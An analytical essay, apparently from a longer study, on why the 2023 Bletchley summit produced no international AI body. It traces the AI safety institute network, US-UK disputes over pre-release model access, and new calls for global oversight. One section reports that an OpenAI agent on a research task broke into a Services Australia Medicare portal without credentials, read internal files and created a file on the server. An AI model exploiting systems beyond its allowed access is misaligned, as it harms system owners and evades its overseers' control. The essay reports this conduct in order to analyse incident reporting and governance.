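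Modest duplication is probably worth having, as it is for testing, but because the assessments share a chair, each is a less independent check on the other.

The two assessments are more likely to compete for political support than over science. Britain voted for the UN panel in February but urged its members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling differences of opinion, according to the UN. Britain's 2024 rules had already settled these matters for Bengio's other report. Governments that distrust the UN, as the American one does, could prefer the assessment run from London, and those that distrust Britain's allies could prefer the UN's.

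A vote in November 2026 showed how easily the panel can become part of other disputes. In a General Assembly committee, Russia proposed a resolution supporting the panel and the dialogue, with Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-authors. 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026) reported that it passed by 79 votes to 57, with Brazil, India and China in favour. The United States and the European Union objected, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), although the EU had welcomed the panel nine months earlier.

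The Russian account in CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) says Western countries objected to sharing technology and to language against monopolies. If so, they were not objecting to the panel's science. The full General Assembly was due to vote in December.

Disputes like this give Britain a reason not to hand its report to the UN, which would otherwise be the obvious long-term home. But if the report stays in London, it depends on the budget and goodwill of one government. The UN panel's future is also uncertain, because the General Assembly can decide in its 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact whether the panel and the dialogue should continue.

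## Testing the explanations against events from 2024 to 2026

Events since 2023 bear on three explanations for why Bletchley produced no international AI body. If governments lacked only time, they should have built something more permanent once they had more of it. If they needed American consent, their plans should have changed when Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden in January 2025. If national institutes are enough, they should be able to cope when an AI system in one country does damage in another. The calls for international action in 2026 also help show whether anyone still wants an international body.

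### What governments did with more time

At the Seoul summit, six months after Sunak's closed session on testing, the same ten countries and the EU expressed a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners" in the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024). They listed possible joint steps, such as sharing information about models, writing tests, monitoring harms and safety incidents, and setting up shared technical resources. But they committed only to steps that "may include" these, and did not mention money, staff, an office or a deadline.

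The network first met in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its members came from Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the European Commission. Germany and Italy had backed the Seoul statement but did not join separately. Kenya had not been in the closed session at Bletchley, so the network was slightly broader than the original group of like-minded countries. In their mission statement, *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), published by Canada's industry ministry, ISED, the members called themselves "technical organisations" and planned to advance AI safety, help governments understand the risks and suggest solutions.

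The first joint exercise was on Llama 3.1. Later exercises involved more members and covered several languages and AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own.

In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They also made Britain the Network Coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025) confirms that all ten members stayed.

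The network met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed its first guidance on best practice. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains that the guidance is for outside evaluators. It covers how to choose a test, get a model to perform at its best, keep records and make results comparable. Comparability had been a problem in 2024, when American and British cyber tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave different results.

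Individual members also published advice on questions the network had left open. Canada's institute argued for being open about methods but withholding dangerous details, such as test questions on biological weapons. France's recommended that evaluators who are short of time, computing power, access and expertise start with light tests and go further only where the results could change a decision. A common testing centre would have eased this shortage by pooling its members' resources, but the network only helps each institute use its own resources better.

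None of these documents gives the network a budget, its own staff or any power over companies or members. If Kenya wants to know whether a new American model is dangerous, it can follow the network's guidance, but it has to obtain the model and find testers itself.

The technical work has therefore deepened while the organisation has barely changed. This counts somewhat against the view that time was the main obstacle. The IAEA and CERN both took longer to found than the three years and one month between Bletchley and December 2026, so it is too early to expect a finished treaty. But by the same stage, governments had agreed the IAEA's statute and given CERN a provisional council, and no public document shows that the network's members have begun to negotiate.

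The network's defenders could answer that it doesn't need to become an organisation. Rebecca Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, called the network one of the "most tangible policy innovations" of the summits. But Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, also wanted to link the network to the UN's scientific panel so that more of the world could help decide what the institutes measure, which the network's ten members cannot easily achieve alone.

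Minutes of the meetings in San Francisco and San Diego would help settle the matter. The organisers' explanation would be much more plausible if a member proposed a common budget or secretariat and the others asked for more time to consider it. If nobody raised the idea in two years, a lack of time probably wasn't the obstacle.

### The change of government in Washington

Trump's return was a fair test of the power explanation. The strong form of that explanation predicts that the network would collapse or lose its American member, and a weaker form predicts that the other governments would adjust their institutions to what the new administration would tolerate.

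At the Paris summit in February 2025, Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign a declaration on open, inclusive and safe AI that about 60 states had approved, including France, Germany, India and China. The same week, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the British institute the AI Security Institute. According to a Spanish-language news report by Cronicaweb, *Keir Starmer elige seguridad de inteligencia artificial sobre preocupaciones de seguridad ‘despierta’*, the institute would no longer look at bias or freedom of speech. Some people thought that siding with Washington on AI might spare Britain in Trump's trade war.

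The United States and Britain may have had different reasons for not signing the Paris declaration. People briefed on the American decision complained that the text did not clearly distinguish democratic from authoritarian uses of AI, and that China had signed it. Britain objected that the declaration was vague about global governance and neglected national security. Britain had put national security at the centre of its own institute since 2023, so it could have reached that view without pressure from Washington.

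The British institute changed its name almost four months before the American one, which counts against the idea that the US government dictated the renamings. In June 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and complained that governments had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations". The network dropped "safety" from its name six months later. The British government was either anticipating what the US government wanted or following its own preferences.

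Renaming the American institute also changed less than Lutnick's language suggested. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* reports that the centre would still make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluate cyber, biological and chemical risks. It also gained two tasks, examining foreign systems for hidden weaknesses and resisting what the administration saw as excessive regulation by foreign governments. With the second task, the centre could hardly lead a campaign for an international regulator, but it could and did remain in a network that compared testing methods.

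The word "safety" was already fading from use before Trump returned. Britain held an "AI Safety Summit" in 2023, but the next meeting, in May 2024, was called the "AI Seoul Summit". India called its February 2026 meeting the AI Impact Summit. That month the network published a list of open questions about evaluation, and the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* described the network's work as strengthening the science. In July the network had the same ten members as before the summit and still had no organisation of its own.

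The network kept its American member and its technical work but dropped a word the US government disliked. This supports the weaker form of the power explanation but is poor evidence for the strong form, perhaps because the network never asked for anything the US government would have wanted to refuse.

#### Who sees the models first

The dispute over access to new models in September 2026 was a more demanding test. The British institute was not allowed to examine Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 before its release on 1 September. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told MPs that no organisation outside the United States had received access. Anthropic and OpenAI launched more models on 22 September, and Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share them with Britain until American officials had tested them.

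The request that OpenAI and Anthropic withhold models from the UK agency came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. A senior American official explained the request by saying "they're American companies" and claimed that the policy covered every new frontier model. Yet Britain had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, which fits the official's account only if American testers had seen it first. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

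The US government reversed its position within three weeks. On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced that the institute would keep its pre-release access to the most powerful models. The Reuters story *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026) described a softer American stance on international safety work. According to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, Narayan was asked how long the arrangement would last and replied that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

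This is the best evidence that American consent matters. As far as the public record shows, the White House put Britain's access in doubt with a request to two companies and needed no new law. It could do this even though the American testing centre is much smaller than Britain's. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts the American budget at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British one. The centre has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and in October the White House planned to move three of its senior officials closer to the president's staff, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

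The Biden administration published joint tests with Britain, whereas the Trump administration wanted to go first and then let Britain in, so the episode does not show that Washington would have blocked a common centre in 2023. It also complicates the case for an international testing centre, because a centre that depended on companies' goodwill could have lost its access in the same way. Only a treaty or a US law would have protected that access. The text of the White House request, and whatever Britain offered in return for the reversal, would show whether Washington was worried about security, its companies' secrets or keeping control.

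### The breach of an Australian government portal

In June 2026 one of OpenAI's agents broke into a website run by Services Australia, which runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending for an internal test. The agent first tried and failed to get unpublished data from another Australian institution. It then found a way to make the Medicare statistics server carry out its instructions without an account or password.

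The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said there was no sign that it had reached anyone's personal information. The damage was therefore modest, but the warning took a long time to arrive. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament.

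| Date in 2026, Australian time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal; it was still 18 June in the United States |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident after reviewing past agent runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia mailbox for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff find the email in a daily check |
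| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the weakness and reports the incident to the Australian Signals Directorate |
| 19 September | By now the prime minister's office, cybersecurity officials and Australia's AI Safety Institute know |
| 23 September | Albanese makes the breach public in New York |

Australia first learned of the breach from OpenAI, 83 days after it happened. OpenAI had known for at least 29 of those days, which it said it spent "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Prime Minister Albanese called the use of a public mailbox unacceptable. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* adds that Services Australia alerted the Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency.

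Australia and the United States both belonged to the network, whose founders had listed monitoring safety incidents as a possible joint activity. The network's Australian member learned of the breach three months after it happened and nine days after OpenAI's email.

The institutes' defenders can reasonably reply that governments designed these bodies to test models, not to respond to emergencies, and that the nine days were a failure of communication inside the Australian government that an international body would not have fixed. The organisers of Bletchley also did not claim that national testing would be enough forever.

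But the incident shows a gap in testing before release. The internal agent lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, and it did its damage while OpenAI was evaluating it. A government institute that receives a model a few weeks before launch can't prevent harm during the company's own earlier tests. Someone would have to supervise how developers contain their agents, and for a company in California that would have to be American authorities or an international body those authorities accept.

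Without such a power, an international body could not have stopped the agent in June either. A body with only a duty to report could have saved most of the 29 days between OpenAI's discovery and its email. Nuclear safety offers a precedent. Five months after the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986, governments adopted a convention that obliges states to give early notice of nuclear accidents that could spread radiation across borders. They negotiated it at the IAEA, which already had the staff and the meeting rooms. AI has no equivalent organisation where governments could negotiate as quickly.

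National law could close part of the gap. Australia is considering AI safety legislation for 2027, and an American task force announced in October that developers must report security incidents involving their models. But if those reports go only to the American government, other governments will still depend on American officials to warn them. It would be most useful to learn whether the American or British institute knew about the breach before 10 September. If either knew and did not pass the warning on, the network failed to do something its members had said they might do. If neither knew, no institute could have warned Australia, and the failure was that nobody had required OpenAI to tell them.

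### The return of calls for international action

In 2023, OpenAI's leaders thought an international authority would be needed eventually. By the autumn of 2026, many more people thought some international arrangement was needed soon, but they rarely meant an organisation with its own staff.

On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay whose title closely resembled that of a July open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". ANI reported that he proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for others. According to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, Amodei turned to legislation in a second part, published in November, and proposed risk assessments,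 audits and measures to manage the pace of development.

Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman took their warnings to the UN Security Council on 23 September, the day Albanese, also in New York, revealed the Medicare breach. The Council can impose binding obligations on states, but the United States and China can each veto them. The briefing is better evidence that the two executives were alarmed than that they had a plan for an institution.

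#### The White House accord

Six days later the leading companies signed an agreement with one government. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence uses Trump's new official name for AI. Its signatories are Trump, Elon Musk, and the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. Yadav lists the company signatories in *Trump officially renames Artificial Intelligence to 'Super Intelligence'*.

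The companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, to commission outside assessments, and to create independent board committees that would receive the auditors' reports and make sure problems were fixed. Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and "morally binding". The accord gives no role to other governments, although the models are used worldwide, and one of its purposes is to preserve America's technological lead.

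As with the 2023 testing statement, a company can withdraw from the accord without breaking the law. But at Bletchley, companies accepted that governments should have a role in testing, whereas under the accord they hire their own auditors. Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, has 120 days to recommend a federal response, which includes reviewing how companies report breaches, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*.

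#### The scientists' proposal

On 13 October about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to set standards for containing AI systems capable of cyberattacks. The body would also keep a registry of serious incidents, which the scientists wanted to make public eventually. They thought voluntary commitments were not enough. Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), which carries the Reuters story, adds that they wanted developers to keep such systems disconnected from outside networks at first.

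This request is more precise than most of those made in 2023. An inspector who checks whether a test computer has an internet connection does not need to know how to make a virus, so the problem of secret test questions largely disappears. A registry would also have dealt directly with the delay in the Australian case. But companies would still have to let inspectors into their most sensitive facilities, and the proposal would need the consent of the United States and China, where most of those facilities are. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, had already told Reuters that the AI Act was sufficient for the risks from rogue systems. Her answer fits the explanation that existing forums and laws leave little room for a new body.

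#### Britain tries again

Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister since July 2026, has revived parts of the British ambition of 2023. In New York in September he spoke of a "single set of global principles and standards", and Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme". The power explanation would predict almost exactly these positions, though Burnham asked for common standards, not a regulator.

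On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that he wanted the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. He listed four principles: humans should be able to see when AI goes wrong and intervene, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and AI should serve the public good. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in December 2026 and will host the leaders in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027.

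He based the case on a letter in which the AI Security Institute warned, while admitting great uncertainty, that AI's capabilities could outpace people's ability to control them. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the institute also found that current safety techniques had "significant limitations". In 2023 the organisers wanted to set up a testing team before making rules. That team has now told a prime minister that the risks justify action, which weakens the argument for waiting.

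The compact isn't a plan for an international body. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* mentions no secretariat, budget or inspectors. But Burnham also offered to open "the capabilities and expertise" of the British institute to other countries. This is close to the testing hub that some officials had reportedly wanted at Bletchley. He did not offer those countries a vote on what the institute tests, a limitation the hub proposal shared.

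More countries may accept the offer now than would have in 2023. In April 2026 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that many countries wanted to learn from the institute after it tested Anthropic's Mythos model, and that Britain would work with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). The governor of the Bank of England, Andrew Bailey, has called for more international cooperation on testing new models (Cyprus Mail, *Burnham to highlight 'huge risks' of frontier AI*, 2026). These countries could share a testing centre without waiting for the United States or China, if AI companies gave it access to their models.

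Burnham hopes to copy Gordon Brown, who used the G20 presidency to strengthen financial regulation after the 2008 crisis. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico analysis, lists the obstacles as American reservations, Chinese ambitions, divisions inside Burnham's government and very little time. The precedent is more encouraging than this list, because at the London summit of April 2009 the G20 turned an existing forum into the Financial Stability Board, a permanent body with a secretariat in Basel. But governments had just lived through a financial collapse, and the United States supported the change.

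Others have produced only principles. On 4 December, King Charles III gathered representatives of Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic for the publication of ten guidelines on responsible AI, including constant human control. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, published them, according to the Associated Press' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*.

Demand for international action has clearly returned, but demand for an international body comes mainly from scientists. Heads of government prefer standards, compacts and direct channels such as the new dialogue between Washington and Beijing. The text that the G20 agrees in Manchester will be the best test so far. If it creates a secretariat or a duty to report incidents to a common registry, the failure to create an international body in 2023 will look more like a matter of timing. If Britain proposes such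 a body and the United States strikes it out, that will be the first documented refusal to support the power explanation. If Britain never proposes one, the British government may be as much of an obstacle as the American government.

### The records that could settle the dispute

The public record of 2023 consists mostly of speeches, press reports and two hearings before a committee of MPs. Better evidence almost certainly exists.

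British cabinet papers would show what officials put to Sunak before his June speech. A costed option for an authority in London would show that he had a real plan, while a note containing only press lines would suggest a slogan. Papers from September and October would show whether ministers adopted the testing hub as policy or only some officials hoped for it. The government normally transfers such papers to the National Archives after 20 years, so historians may have to wait until about 2044, and it can withhold material that would damage national security or foreign relations.

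Sunak met the heads of leading AI companies on 24 May 2023, after OpenAI had called for an international authority and before the first reported British dismissal of the idea. An official note of the meeting would show whether the companies raised the idea and, if so, how he answered.

Diplomatic correspondence matters most for the explanations that involve other governments. Messages between London and Washington from June to October 2023 would show whether Britain asked the United States to rely on a British hub, and when Britain learned of the plan for an American institute. Messages to Ottawa, Tokyo, Paris and Berlin would show whether Britain offered its allies a share in its own institute. If it never did, an allied refusal is unlikely to explain the outcome. Correspondence with Beijing could test Clifford's account that the organisers excluded China from the testing session from the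 start. Some American records may appear sooner, because people can request Biden White House documents from January 2030, though classified ones can stay closed much longer.

Interviews could fill some of these gaps now. Clifford and Mian answered MPs' questions a week after the summit, when they had good reason to defend it, and nobody asked them directly whether Britain had sought an international body. Raimondo's staff, Chinese officials and the negotiators for France, Germany and Japan could say what they were offered and what they would have accepted. Accounts given years later would be less guarded but less reliable, since people tend to remember their choices as more deliberate than they were.

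Sunak is the most important witness, but he is now a senior adviser to Anthropic, one of the companies whose models his institute was set up to test. The committee that reviews former ministers' jobs found no suggestion that he had taken any decision in office in expectation of the role, according to the UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*. Even so, a historian would want to check his account against documents.

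Such documents can add a lot of detail, as they did in the Australian case. Within about two months of Albanese's announcement, a senator's request had produced emails showing the date, and sometimes the minute, when each office learned of the breach. No one has yet obtained comparable records for the five months before Bletchley.
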